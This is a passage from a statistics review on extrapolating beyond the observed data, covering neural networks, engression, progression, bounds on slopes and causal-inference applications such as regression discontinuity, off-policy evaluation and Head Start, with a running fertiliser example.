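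A network like this can extrapolate only functions that are nearly straight along rays from the origin. In the experiments, it failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, it succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the predictors, which has a kink at zero but is straight along every ray.

The network isn't guaranteed to extrapolate even a linear function correctly. Xu and colleagues prove that it learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the data include a connected region that reaches out from the origin in every direction. When they held one predictor fixed, or restricted some predictors to positive or to negative values, the errors outside the data became much larger. With a single predictor, the condition requires data on both sides of zero. Fertiliser doses are never negative, so even if the gain were exactly proportional to the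 dose, the theorem would not guarantee a correct prediction at dose 12. Ordinary linear regression needs only two different doses to recover the line. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's greater flexibility, since it can represent many nonlinear functions that fit the same data.

Networks become linear beyond the data, as some researchers find, but their behaviour there is also arbitrary, as others say. Each trained network continues along a straight line, but two networks that fit the data equally well can have different slopes where the data end. A small difference in slope there becomes a large difference in prediction far away.

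Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, look at the same straight segments inside the data. A straight segment of width h that joins two points on a curve misses the curve by at most h²·|f″|/8 between those points, where f″ is the curve's second derivative. They trained a network with ten units on x² between −1 and 4, and its error reached 0.27. In another experiment, they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150 for a network with twelve units. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use only rose from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the kinks.

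On the fertiliser curve, a closer fit inside the data does not remove the error outside it. Suppose a network follows the curve with straight segments of width 1 that meet it at whole-numbered doses. Its largest error inside the data is 0.125. Its last segment runs from 48 at dose 8 to 49.5 at dose 9, and extending that segment to dose 12 gives 54, which is 6 too high. With segments of width 0.1, the largest error inside the data falls to 0.00125, but the prediction at dose 12 is 52.65, still 4.65 too high. As the segments shrink further, the error inside the data approaches zero, while the error at dose 12 approaches 4.5.

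### Other activation functions

Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with three other activation functions. They found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the function they have to learn, so choosing an activation is much like choosing a formula for the curve. A network built from hyperbolic tangents could extrapolate a hyperbolic tangent if the training range was wide enough, but it could not extrapolate the other functions. A network built from squares could extrapolate a quadratic with two layers but not with four, because repeated squaring gives polynomials of higher degree.

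The theorem doesn't automatically extend to the smooth activations that are common in practice. A single unit with one of these, GELU, behaves like a ReLU with a rounded corner, approaching zero on one side and a straight line on the other. Rocha and colleagues measured a whole GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides of the data. The likely reason is that a negative input weight reverses which side of a unit slopes. A network normally has units of both orientations, so some of them slope on each side of the data.

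Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model is correct outside its data only if it has the same structure as the mechanism that produced the data. That seems true for exact predictions, and it explains why ReLU networks can learn linear functions. But it's too strict a standard for practical use. The Lipschitz limit L = 10 gave bounds at dose 12 that contain the true value, without any formula for the curve.

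### Noise that enters before the function

Trees and networks extrapolate in a particular way whether or not the user has thought about it. Some newer methods start from an explicit assumption. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, makes an assumption about where the noise comes from.

The usual regression model, Y = g(X) + η, adds the noise η to the outcome. Engression instead assumes Y = g(X + η), which adds the noise to the predictor before g is applied. (The full model also allows an extra linear term in X.) For example, suppose the fertiliser spreader misses its setting by up to 1 unit either way, with symmetric errors that have the same distribution at every setting, and the gain depends only on the amount a that actually lands, through g(a) = 10a − a²/2. Some fields with the setting 9 then receive nearly 10 units, so their gains give information about a dose to which the spreader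 was never set.

The researchers don't know how much each field received, but they can work it out in two steps if g increases up to 10.

1. The median gain at setting 8 is g(8) = 48, because half the fields get more than 8 units and half get less. At setting 7 the highest gain is also 48. So the spreader's largest error must be 1 unit.
2. At setting 9 the highest gain is 50. Those fields must have received 10 units, so g(10) = 50.

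With enough data, the same comparison works for every quantile, not just the highest gain, so it recovers the whole error distribution and the whole curve up to 10.

In general, Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression identifies g up to the highest observed value of the predictor plus the largest value of the noise. More noise therefore extends the range over which g is identified, whereas in ordinary regression it only makes estimates less accurate. If the noise has no upper limit, g is identified everywhere, although any finite sample contains a largest error. They also prove that if the noise is instead added to the outcome and g is known only to be increasing, there is no limit on how large g could be beyond the data, which agrees with the lack of an upper bound at dose 12.

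To use this information, a method has to fit the entire distribution of outcomes and not just their average. Engression trains a neural network that takes the predictor and a random number and returns a simulated outcome. It minimises

E|Y − Y₁| − ½·E|Y₁ − Y₂|,

where Y is the observed outcome and Y₁ and Y₂ are two independent simulated outcomes at the same value of the predictor. The first term penalises simulated outcomes that are far from the real one. The second rewards them for differing from each other, without which the network would simply return the median every time. The sum is smallest when the simulated distribution matches the true one.

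The guarantee is better for medians than for averages. In the example, the median gain at setting 10 is g(10), which is identified. The average gain there is not identified, because half of those fields receive more than 10 units. Shen and Meinshausen calculate how uncertain the average remains when the slope of g is between 0 and some L. At setting 10, one unit beyond the data, ordinary regression leaves a range of width L. If the errors are evenly spread between −1 and 1, engression reduces that width to L/4. At setting 12, three units beyond the data, it reduces the width only from 3L to 2L, which is 20 if L = 10.

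Unlike most assumptions about untried doses, this one has consequences the researchers can check. If all the scatter comes from the spreader, the scatter should be large where the curve is steep and small where the curve is flat. With evenly spread errors, individual gains would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 at setting 1 and 0.6 at setting 9. A standard deviation of 10 at every dose, as in the earlier calculations, would clearly contradict the model.

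Shen and Meinshausen also examine what happens when the assumption about noise is wrong, using an extreme case with a quadratic g and data at only two values of the predictor. Two averages can't determine a parabola, so the error of least squares outside the data can be arbitrarily large. If the noise is added to the predictor before g is applied, as engression assumes, engression recovers the parabola with an error of order n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. If the noise is added to the outcome instead, engression converges to the straight line through the two averages. For the true curve x + x² with data at 2 and 4, that line is 7x − 8, which gives 34 at x = 6. The true value is 42, and more data won't close the gap. Shen and Meinshausen call the line a useful fallback. It is at least stable, but someone who sees only the prediction can't tell that the method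 has fallen back on it.

### A straight line after rescaling

Buriticá and Engelke instead consider the many predictors, such as daily rainfall, that have no obvious upper limit. The largest observation of such a predictor keeps growing as the sample does, so a value above the largest one observed may still be on the support, in the sense used here. Their method, progression, is designed to predict the conditional median at such values, which is the outcome that half the cases with a given predictor value exceed.

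The first step replaces each value of the predictor and the outcome with a score for how rare it is. Both scores follow the Laplace distribution, which has two exponential tails. For values above the median, the score is −log(2p), where p is the share of cases that exceed the value. A value exceeded by one case in 100 scores 3.9, and one exceeded by one in 1,000 scores 6.2. Each further tenfold drop in p adds 2.3.

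To see why this helps, suppose that river flow were an increasing function of rainfall with no noise at all. The wettest 1% of days would also be the 1% with the highest flow, so the two scores would always be equal. Plotted against each other they would form a straight line with slope 1, however strongly the original curve bends. Buriticá and Engelke show that with noise the relation often still becomes nearly straight for large scores. They assume that

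median of Y* = a·x* + b·(x*)^β + a remainder that vanishes as x* grows,

where x* and Y* are the scores, a is between −1 and 1, and β is at least 0 and less than 1. If rainfall and flow were jointly normal, for example, the slope a would be the share of the variance in flow that rainfall explains.

The method fits this line to the larger observations and extends it. To convert scores back into amounts of rain and water, including amounts larger than any on record, it then uses a standard result of extreme value theory that values above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This family of curves has one parameter for scale and one for the heaviness of the tail.

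Under these assumptions, Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of the approximation goes to zero, even for predictor values beyond the threshold. In the basic version, these values can be rarer than the threshold by any fixed factor, such as 100. Further conditions on the tails extend the range, in some cases without limit. Because the error is relative, a 5% error counts the same for a flow of 50 as for one of 5,000.

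The noise can't have a much heavier tail than the signal, and in most of the paper's examples the regression function must behave roughly like a power of x for large x. This is a global restriction, although a fairly loose one. The theorem also requires a predictor without an upper limit, so it doesn't apply to the fertiliser trial, where the researchers stopped at dose 9 and wouldn't use higher doses in a larger trial.

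In their simulations, progression predicted better beyond the training range than random forests and than forests that fit local straight lines. If the noise enters before the function is applied, they expect engression to do better still, because it uses that structure directly.

Buriticá and Engelke have a theorem for progression, and they extend the method to several predictors by assuming additivity. Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, are therefore too harsh when they object that progression handles only one predictor and lacks formal guarantees. Still, the theorem is about an approximation with known parameters, so it doesn't bound the error of an estimate from a particular sample, and it covers one predictor at a time. Leroux and colleagues prove bounds for finite samples, but they assume that,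 far from the origin, the quantiles of the outcome depend on the direction of the predictors and not on their size. This makes their predictions constant along each ray, whereas those of a ReLU network are linear.

### Simulations in which the assumption is true

Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds assume that a derivative stays within its observed range. Their simulations test whether the method estimates the bounds correctly when this assumption holds, but not whether the assumption holds in practice.

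Pfister and Bühlmann let each predictor range from −2 to 2, divided that range into four equal intervals, and removed one interval at random for each predictor. The true function depended only on the first predictor and consisted of four straight pieces. They drew the slopes so that the slope in the missing interval stayed within the range of the other three. For each combination of sample size (six values from 100 to 1,600) and number of predictors (two or eight), they generated 50 data sets and applied the method on top of four kinds of regression.

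The estimated bounds approached the correct ones as the sample grew when the researchers used random forests, support vector regression or neural networks. They didn't when the researchers fitted a straight line by least squares, because a line can't follow the bends even where there are data. Outside the data, the regressions' own predictions differed, but the midpoints of the bounds were nearly the same whichever regression the researchers started from.

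In 22 of the 50 data sets with two predictors and 1,600 observations, the assumption determined the function outside the data as well as inside. This happens, for example, when the missing part of the curve is in the middle and is the steepest part. In the fertiliser trial, the curve rises by 10 between doses 4 and 6, an average slope of 5. If no observed slope were above 5, the curve could rise that much only with a slope of exactly 5 throughout, and m(5) would have to be 37.

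In the simulations, Pfister and Bühlmann also compared two measures for flagging predictions that may be unreliable: their extrapolation score, which is based on the width of the bounds, and the distance to the nearest observation. Half the test points were off the support. They sorted the points by each measure and added them one by one, starting with the lowest value, while tracking the average error. When the points were sorted by distance, the error rose sharply after about 50% of them, as soon as the first ones off the support were added, whereas with the score it stayed low until about 75%.

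The score could therefore identify many points off the support where the prediction was still good. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because only the first predictor mattered and a point could be off the support because of one of the others. This was true of about 43% of the test points off the support with two predictors and about 72% with eight. Distance treats all predictors alike, so it gives false alarms at these points. The score's advantage would be smaller if every predictor mattered.

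However, distance from the training data can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues tested predictions for a wave whose frequency changes with the distance from its centre. A model that had found the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the queries far from the training data using that data alone. Distance-based measures ranked these queries as the most uncertain, while ensembles of neural networks made confident but wrong predictions for them.

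The score worked as well as it did because Pfister and Bühlmann had made sure that the slopes stayed in range. The slopes in the fertiliser trial go out of range.

### Hiding part of the range

Answering the second question, whether an assumption holds in practice, requires real data with a whole range withheld, rather than a random subset as in cross-validation.

Suppose the researchers in the fertiliser trial set aside all fields with doses from 6 to 9 and predict the gains in those fields from doses 0 to 4 alone. They know the average gain at dose 9 is 49.5, so they can check their predictions for that dose. The table also shows what each assumption implies at dose 12 when they use data from the whole trial.

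| Assumption | Dose 9, from doses 0–4 | Correct? | Dose 12, from the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (least squares) | 73.3 | No | 71.4 |
| Slope stays in its observed range | 62 to 82 | No | 52.5 to 79.5 |
| L = 10 | −18 to 82 | Yes | 19.5 to 79.5 |
| Increasing | at least 32 | Yes | at least 49.5 |
| Concave | at most 62 | Yes | at most 52.5 |
| Second derivative stays in its observed range | 49.5 | Yes | 48 |

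The test is worth doing, but it checks an assumption only as far as the data reach. It rules out the straight line and the limit on the slope, both of which also fail at dose 12. Monotonicity passes the test but fails at dose 12, because the average gain begins to fall only after dose 10. The last assumption in the table passes with a perfect score, and it would have had the same score if the true curve had levelled off at 50 from dose 10 onwards. In that case it would have been wrong beyond dose 10, and monotonicity would have been right. An assumption that correctly predicts the result at dose 9 from doses at least 5 units away can still fail at dose 12, only 3 units beyond dose 9.

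The amount of data hidden also matters. If the researchers hide only doses from 8 to 9, the limit on the slope implies an average gain of at least 49.0 over the hidden fields, while the true average is 48.8. With 1,000 hidden fields and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average is about 0.3, so the test would miss this discrepancy of 0.2 units. Hiding doses from 6 to 9 increases the discrepancy to 6.5 units, which the test would easily detect, but leaves the researchers less data to learn from.

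Shen and Meinshausen ran a test of this kind on air-quality measurements, predicting the concentration of nitrogen oxides from that of a group of hydrocarbons. They trained only on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon values and predicted the rest. They used both engression and least squares to fit networks with three to nine layers, repeating each fit ten times from different random starting points. Inside the training range, the two methods did about equally well. Beyond it, the least-squares predictions scattered widely, especially for deeper networks, while the engression predictions stayed close to the data for some distance before they drifted.

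This supports the idea that noise enters before the function in these measurements, at least near the training range. The least-squares networks had all fitted the same data, so the scatter among them shows how little the data constrained their predictions. Agreement among the engression networks is weaker evidence, because methods that share an assumption can agree and all be wrong. Their agreement with the hidden measurements is better evidence in their favour.

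### Prediction intervals for trees and shellfish

Pfister and Bühlmann tested intervals instead of single predictions. An 80% prediction interval should contain the outcome in 80% of new cases, and this share is called the coverage. In one of their data sets, the task is to predict the dry mass of a tree's leaves from its crown area. In the other, the task is to predict the age of an abalone, a kind of shellfish, from its sex and measurements of its size and weight.

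They built intervals with random forests and with neural networks, and also tried a conformal version of each, which uses a separate part of the data to adjust the intervals to the right coverage. Conformal methods are popular because their coverage guarantee needs almost no assumptions about the regression function, but it does require new cases to resemble the old ones.

Each data set was split into eight parts in two ways, at random and by size (crown area for the trees, length for the abalone). In each round, one part was hidden and predicted from the others. With random splits, all the standard intervals had coverage close to 80%. With splits by size, coverage fell below 80% for some of the hidden ranges, and the conformal adjustment did not prevent this.

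Pfister and Bühlmann then applied their bounds to the upper and lower ends of each interval, assuming that the slopes of both stay within their observed range. This made little difference on the random splits. On the splits by size, the adjusted intervals avoided the shortfall in coverage but were somewhat too wide. When they sorted cases by extrapolation score, the standard and adjusted intervals had similar coverage at low scores. At high scores, the standard intervals covered too few cases and the adjusted ones covered more than necessary.

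The comparison shows that random splits can make a method look reliable when it isn't, but it is weaker evidence about the assumption itself. Pfister and Bühlmann take the coverage as evidence that the assumption holds in both data sets, but an interval can reach 80% coverage just by being wide. The range from −18 to 82 in the fertiliser table contained the right answer, but it would also have contained many wrong ones. Low coverage on a hidden range can refute an assumption, but high coverage supports it only if the intervals are also narrow.

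Six of the eight withheld ranges had data on both sides, so the method only had to fill a gap, as at dose 5. Only the ranges of smallest and largest sizes tested prediction beyond the data, as at dose 12. For predicting the leaf mass of a tree larger than any in the sample, the most relevant evidence is the result for the range of largest sizes, and even the trees in that range are smaller than the one being predicted.

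### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters can test extrapolation without withholding data, because a model trained on past weather will sooner or later have to predict a day that is hotter or wetter than any in its training data. They can then compare its forecast with that of a physical model, which calculates the weather from equations for the motion and heat of the air.

Buriticá and Engelke noted in 2024 that AI models beat physical ones on average but had difficulty with extreme events, particularly those that required extrapolation. In their review, Engelke and colleagues cite three 2025 studies, led by Pasche, Sun and Zhang, for the finding that data-driven models generalise less well than physical ones to events more extreme than any training example. Data-driven models can still score well on average because record-breaking days are too rare to affect the average much.

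This test compares two sets of assumptions. The equations of a physical model are global restrictions, since they link the behaviour of air at 50 degrees to its behaviour at 20. They also rest on evidence from outside the weather records, including laboratory experiments. A flexible network has to learn the same links from the weather in its training data. The finding means only that physical models lose less accuracy on record events than networks do, not that they are accurate for those events. Each new record tests both kinds of model only up to that record.

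A temperature that breaks the record in one city may be ordinary in another, and a global model has trained on data from both. Whether the record temperature lies outside the support of the training data then depends on its combination with the other predictors, such as location, season and air pressure.

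## Applied studies that predict effects outside the observed range

Unlike weather forecasters who predict a record, researchers who predict a policy's effect outside their data usually don't find out whether they were right, because nobody has experienced the outcome they need to observe. They can only test their assumption where they have data and show how the answer changes when they weaken that assumption.

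### Above the cutoff score

Many programmes admit people by score. Suppose students get financial aid if they score at least c in an exam. The effect of aid at any score is the difference between average outcomes with and without aid at that score, but the data include outcomes with aid only at scores of c or above, and outcomes without aid only at scores below c. Continuity lets us estimate both averages only at c, using students just above and just below it. A regression discontinuity design therefore identifies the effect for students who barely qualified, but not for those who qualified easily.

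Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, examine what is needed to extend the result to higher scores. Their application is ACCES, a Colombian financial aid programme for students who do well in the national school-leaving exam, and the outcome is enrolment in higher education.

To illustrate their bounds with invented figures, suppose 40% of students just below the cutoff enrol. Among students who qualified for aid, suppose 65% enrol at 50 points above the cutoff and 80% at 250 points above it.

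If enrolment without aid never falls as the score rises, at least 40% of the students 50 points above the cutoff would have enrolled without it, so the aid raised their enrolment by at most 25 percentage points. But up to 100% of them might have enrolled without aid, so it could have lowered enrolment by as much as 35 percentage points. Monotonicity gives a useful bound on only one side, as it did at dose 12.

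A Lipschitz limit bounds the effect from above and below. If enrolment without aid changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per exam point, then enrolment without aid is between 30% and 50% for these students, and the effect is between 15 and 35 percentage points. For students 250 exam points above the cutoff, the same limit allows enrolment without aid to be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

A policy change in Colombia helped with this. Until 2008 the whole country had one cutoff, −850, on a scale where higher scores are better. From 2009 each region had its own cutoff, which was −571 in one region. Applicants there with scores between −850 and −571 got no aid, so their enrolment shows how often unaided students with such scores enrol. But they were different students from the earlier applicants, and their region was among the most advantaged in the country.

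In 2021 Matias Cattaneo and colleagues used these data, assuming that the gap in unaided enrolment between the two groups is the same at every score. The gap at −850 then determines what the earlier applicants' enrolment would have been without aid at higher scores. Okamoto and Ozaki find an exactly constant gap hard to justify, and they consider two weaker assumptions. The first is that the gap changes by a limited amount per exam point. The second is only that unaided enrolment rises with the score and is never higher among the earlier applicants than in the comparison region.

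To continue the example, suppose unaided enrolment in the comparison region is 50% at the old cutoff, 54% at 50 points above it and 70% at 250 points above. The table gives the effect of aid on the earlier applicants, in percentage points.

| Assumption | 50 points above | 250 points above |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 21 | 20 |
| Gap changes by at most 0.1 per exam point | 16 to 26 | −5 to 45 |
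| Monotonicity in score and between groups | 11 to 25 | 10 to 40 |
| Limited gap and monotonicity | 16 to 25 | 10 to 40 |

The limit on the gap is most useful near the cutoff. Farther away, monotonicity does all the work.

Okamoto and Ozaki's estimates for 1,365 real students show a similar pattern. Under monotonicity alone, the estimated effect is positive at all five scores they examine, from −800 to −600. At −800, limiting the change in the gap to 0.1 percentage points per exam point makes the bounds much narrower. Raising the limit to 0.2 and then 0.3 widens them again, until monotonicity prevents any further widening. At −600, halving the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 doesn't change the width of the interval.

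They chose 0.1 because the gap changed no faster than that at most of the scores below −850, where neither group received aid. They also checked the order of the groups at the old cutoff, where, with 95% confidence, unaided enrolment was at least 6.9 percentage points lower among the earlier applicants. Both checks are reassuring, but neither covers the scores for which the study predicts the effect.

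Okamoto and Ozaki also show that two restrictions can together exclude values that each allows separately. Suppose an unobserved curve starts at 0 when x = 0. It never falls, and the gap between it and the comparison curve eˣ can change by at most 2 per unit of x. At x = 1, monotonicity alone gives a lower bound of 0, and the limit on the gap's change alone gives e − 1 − 2 = −0.28. Together they give a sharp lower bound of 0.10, because the comparison curve rises faster than 2 per unit of x once x exceeds 0.69, and the unobserved curve must then rise too to keep the gap from changing too fast.

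### Matching students with the same expected result

Deaner and Kwon (2025), in *Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity*, use a second test score instead of a second cutoff. Their data come from a large school district in the northeastern United States where, in 2001, fifth-grade students who failed either maths or reading had to attend summer school or repeat the year. Deaner and Kwon want to know how moving a pass mark would have affected test scores a year later. That depends on how students who passed would have done with summer school, or how students who failed would have done without it.

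With two tests, the cutoff is a line, called the frontier, rather than a single score. Students on the frontier score exactly at the pass mark in one subject and at or above it in the other. Continuity identifies average results with and without summer school at every point on this line.

To predict effects away from the frontier, they assume *comonotonicity*. If students with one pair of test scores would do better on average than students with another pair when neither group attends summer school, they would also do better when both attend, and vice versa. Suppose students 20 points above both pass marks average 60 a year later without summer school. Some students on the frontier may also average 60 without it, perhaps because they only just passed maths but are strong in reading. If summer school would raise these frontier students' average to 63, it would also raise the first group's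 to 63. Otherwise one group would do better than the other with summer school, although they do equally well without it.

Comonotonicity is a global restriction that doesn't require a number or a formula. It holds if summer school has the same effect on everyone, or if its effect varies less between groups than their results without it do. It fails if summer school helps weak students so much that they overtake stronger ones. It is testable because it implies that average results with and without summer school rise and fall together along the frontier.

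Deaner and Kwon restrict the sample to 30,741 students within 40 points of the pass marks. In these data, pairs of scores with equal average results form similar lines on both sides of the frontier, as comonotonicity implies, although they leave a formal test for future work. In maths, the estimated effect is positive for students who would otherwise get low or middling results, and smaller for those who would do better. In reading, it is positive throughout and larger for stronger students. These are effects of being required to attend summer school, since some students attended without having to.

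The method can predict the effect of a moderately higher pass mark in maths, but not of a lower one, because everyone on the frontier has at least the pass mark in both subjects. A student slightly below the mark in maths and exactly at it in reading has a lower expected result than anyone on the frontier, so nobody there can serve as a match. In general, if the lines of equal average results ran parallel to the frontier, the method couldn't predict any effects away from it.

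With more than two characteristics, researchers can weaken comonotonicity by assuming it only among students who share the remaining ones, such as family income. Each student then needs a match on the frontier with the same income, which may not exist. If comonotonicity is false, the estimate is still a weighted average of effects for students on the frontier, but it need not equal the effect on the students whom a new pass mark would bring in.

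If a district raised its pass mark, it would soon learn how the additional students do after summer school. But it would no longer see how such students do without it, so it would have to estimate the effect by comparing them with an earlier year's students and assuming that the two years are alike.

### Options that some people never get

In other applications, the gap in the data depends on who gets which option. *Overlap* means that every kind of person has some chance of getting each option. If doctors never give a drug to patients over 80, for instance, overlap fails, and the drug's average result for those patients is outside the support of the data.

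Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study how a company or hospital can use records collected under one decision rule to judge how well another would do. The usual method reweights each recorded outcome by the new rule's probability of choosing that option, divided by the old rule's. This fails when the old rule's probability is zero. They therefore split the new rule's average outcome into two parts. The records identify the part for people and options that the old rule covered, and a Lipschitz limit bounds the rest.

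Suppose a website's new rule would show 10% of visitors an article that the old rule never showed to people like them. Their click rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so without further assumptions the overall click rate can only be placed in a range 10 percentage points wide. Suppose also that visitors are described by characteristics that run from 0 to 1, and that each visitor in the 10% is within 0.1 of someone who did see the article. If the click rate changes by at most L = 0.5 per unit of distance, it is known to within 0.05 either way for each visitor in the 10%, and the range for the overall rate narrows to at most 1 percentage point.

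Khan and colleagues apply this to visits to Yahoo's front page during one hour in May 2009, when the site chose a featured article at random for every visitor. They kept only the 10,086 visits consistent with a more selective rule. Under that rule, visitors scoring 0.5 or less on a characteristic associated with clicking would see only the more promising half of the articles. They ask what the click rate would be if the threshold were lower, so that more visitors saw the full range. The visits they kept include no one scoring between the new threshold and 0.5 who saw a less promising article.

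With L = 1, the bounds are 73.5% narrower than those from the outcome's range alone if the new threshold is 0.25, and 91.5% narrower if it is 0.4. The assumption looks weak, since L = 1 lets the click rate go from 0 to 1 across the range of a single characteristic, but it narrows the bounds this much because the visitors in question are close to others with data. As L increases, the bounds widen until they are no narrower than those from the outcome's range.

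Khan and colleagues recommend asking which values of L would support a given decision, rather than settling on one L in advance. For example, if Yahoo would adopt a threshold of 0.3 only for a click rate of at least 4.5%, any L up to 0.5 would justify adopting it.

The researchers could check the predictions in this study because they had created the gap themselves by discarding visits. A fitted model's predictions were too high, whereas for larger values of L the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the full data. A company that had actually used the selective rule couldn't have made this comparison.

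They also drew repeated samples from a yeast data set to check how well data can show that L is too small. The fitted function satisfied L = 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 cases but only 10.6% of samples of 10,000, so a limit can look acceptable just because the sample is small.

### Putting a price on extrapolation

A different way to study the effect of an assumption is to make an estimate rely on it less and less. Many regression methods predict with a weighted sum of observed outcomes. In the fertiliser trial, the line through the gains at doses 8 and 9 predicts

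4 × 49.5 − 3 × 48 = 54

at dose 12. The weights, 4 and −3, add up to 1, and applying them to the doses gives 4 × 9 − 3 × 8 = 12. Without negative weights, a weighted average of observed doses can't exceed 9. The negative weight is what takes the prediction beyond the data.

Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, penalise such weights instead of allowing them freely or forbidding them. If xᵢ describes observed case i and x\* the case of interest, they choose the weights wᵢ that minimise

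‖Σ wᵢxᵢ − x\*‖² + λ·Σ wᵢ² + γ·Σ₋ |wᵢ|·‖xᵢ‖^α,

where Σ₋ covers only the cases with negative weights. The first term measures how far the weighted cases are from the case of interest. The second limits the influence of noise, and the third is the penalty on extrapolation, with α set by how smooth the researcher takes departures from linearity to be. With γ = 0, extrapolation costs nothing. When γ is very large, no negative weights remain.

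Whether the penalty helps depends on the true function. In simulations with ten observed cases and a target outside their range, the error rose steadily with γ when the true function was linear. When the true function was 2x₁² + x₂ + x₁x₂, the error first fell and then rose as γ increased. A little extrapolation captured the linear part of this function, but too much extended a straight line where the function curves.

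The fertiliser curve shows the same thing at dose 10, where the true average gain is 50. Weights of 2 and −1 on doses 9 and 8 predict 51, and using dose 9 alone predicts 49.5. Weights of 4/3 and −1/3, which extrapolate only part of the way, give exactly 50, but nobody could choose them without already knowing the true gain.

In their application, Arbour and colleagues ask whether methadone or buprenorphine better prevents relapse among Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use. A trial randomly assigned 1,271 people with opioid use disorder to the two drugs, but it included too few of these women to represent the group. Records of admissions to publicly funded treatment in 2015–2017 describe the group's characteristics, but all the outcomes come from the trial.

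With almost no penalty, the estimates agree with those from linear regression and favour methadone. As γ increases, they shrink towards zero, and for small values of λ some change sign. At the same time, the weighted trial participants become less like the women in question. Arbour and colleagues conclude that the estimates for this group should be treated with caution, and that the credible remedy is a more representative trial.

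Estimates with a large penalty describe a mixture of other trial participants, so the shrinking is not evidence that the drugs work equally well. The estimates across all values of γ also do not bound the true value. At dose 12, for example, changing the weight on dose 8 from −3 to 0 moves the prediction from 54 to 49.5, a range that excludes the true value of 48.

### From childhood test scores to adult life

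Some effects are missing from the data because they take decades to appear. *Identification of Long-Term Treatment Effects via Temporal Links, Observational, and Experimental Data* (Obradović, 2026) studies Head Start, the American preschool programme for low-income children. An experiment that began in 2002 randomly assigned children to the programme but followed them only to third grade. A separate survey followed other children into adulthood, but their families had chosen whether to use Head Start. No data set contains both random assignment and adult outcomes.

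Obradović uses childhood test scores, which appear in both the experiment and the survey, to link the two. The link function gives the average adult outcome for each test score that a child would get, separately with and without Head Start. Obradović proves that without some assumption about this function, the experiment's evidence on how Head Start changes test scores adds nothing to what the survey shows about the long-term effect.

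One possible restriction is that the graduation rate is monotone in the score, meaning that children with higher scores are at least as likely to finish high school. This can narrow the bounds. Suppose the data alone put the graduation rate with Head Start between 70% and 95% for children with a score of 40, and between 60% and 80% for children with a score of 50. If the rate can't fall as the score rises, it must be between 70% and 80% for both groups.

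A second restriction is that the link is the same with and without Head Start, so the programme affects adult life only through test scores. A third, which earlier researchers had used, is that participation is unrelated to the adult outcome among children with the same potential score. The table shows Obradović's estimates of Head Start's effect, in percentage points.

| Adult outcome | No restriction | Monotone link | Same link | Participation unrelated |
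|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | −52.5 to 47.5 | 1.9 to 3.2 | −7.9 to 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Neither working nor studying | −47.4 to 52.6 | −4.6 to −1.5 | −7.2 to 5.1 | −3.0 |
| Involved in crime | −49.9 to 50.1 | −4.0 to −1.2 | −7.4 to 4.8 | −3.2 |
| In poor health | −46.6 to 53.4 | −5.0 to −2.9 | −7.8 to 4.4 | −1.0 |
| Teenage parent | −46.0 to 54.0 | 0.3 to 2.2 | −7.2 to 5.0 | 1.3 |

Without a restriction, the bounds are always 100 points wide and include zero. Monotonicity narrows them to a few points and usually determines the direction of the effect. For average earnings, however, the bounds under monotonicity still range from a loss of $3,841 to a gain of $1,621.

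The assumptions also give conflicting results for finishing high school and for poor health, where the single estimate in the last column is outside the monotone bounds. Obradović suggests that unobserved differences between participants and non-participants may have biased that estimate.

The monotone bounds also warrant caution. They are narrow when the limits at individual scores rise and fall, because few monotone curves then fit between them. Chance variation in those limits can also narrow the bounds, as it did with Okumura and Usui's upper bounds on the return to schooling, and the estimates in the table don't account for sampling error. The method also assumes that children in the experiment and the survey would have responded alike. Average maths scores were 51 in the experiment and 41 in the survey, which makes this assumption less plausible but doesn't refute it.

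Following the children in the experiment into adulthood would be a far better test, at least if the control group had stayed out of Head Start. But about 16% of the children in Obradović's experimental sample did not comply with their assignment.

### Borrowing from places that have tried it

Other regions may have tried a policy that one region has not. Canen and Song (2023), in *Synthetic Decomposition for Counterfactual Predictions*, predict how teenage employment in Texas would change if the state raised its minimum wage from $7.25 to $9. Texas had never had a minimum that high, but states such as California and Washington had.

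Data from Texas can still provide part of the answer. In Canen and Song's model, a worker gets a job if the work is worth at least the minimum wage to the employer. A worker facing a $9 minimum is therefore in the same position as one who is about 19% less productive and faces $7.25. If Texas has such less productive workers, their employment rate is the prediction for the worker facing $9. Only the least productive workers have no such counterpart, because no one in Texas is now in the position they would be in under a higher minimum.

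For these workers, Canen and Song use a weighted average of the relationships in other states. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and they make the average fit Texas as closely as possible where Texas has data. The method depends on the assumption that the same weights remain right where Texas has no data. This is weaker than assuming that Texas is just like California, since no single state has to match Texas.

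Suppose two other regions have tried fertiliser doses up to 12, and their average gains are 12x − 0.7x² and 8x − 0.3x². Neither curve matches the original trial, but their simple average, 10x − 0.5x², matches it exactly. At dose 12 their gains are 43.2 and 52.8, so the predicted gain in the farmer's region is 48. If gains in the farmer's region actually level off at 50 from dose 10, the average fits just as well up to dose 9, but the prediction is wrong.

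Canen and Song provide a formal test of whether some set of weights fits where Texas has data. If none does, the method still makes a prediction from the closest set, but that prediction is no longer justified. They also relax the assumption by letting the weights vary with characteristics that the policy doesn't affect. When the relationships are linear and the assumption holds, the prediction is the same as extending a straight line from the Texas data.

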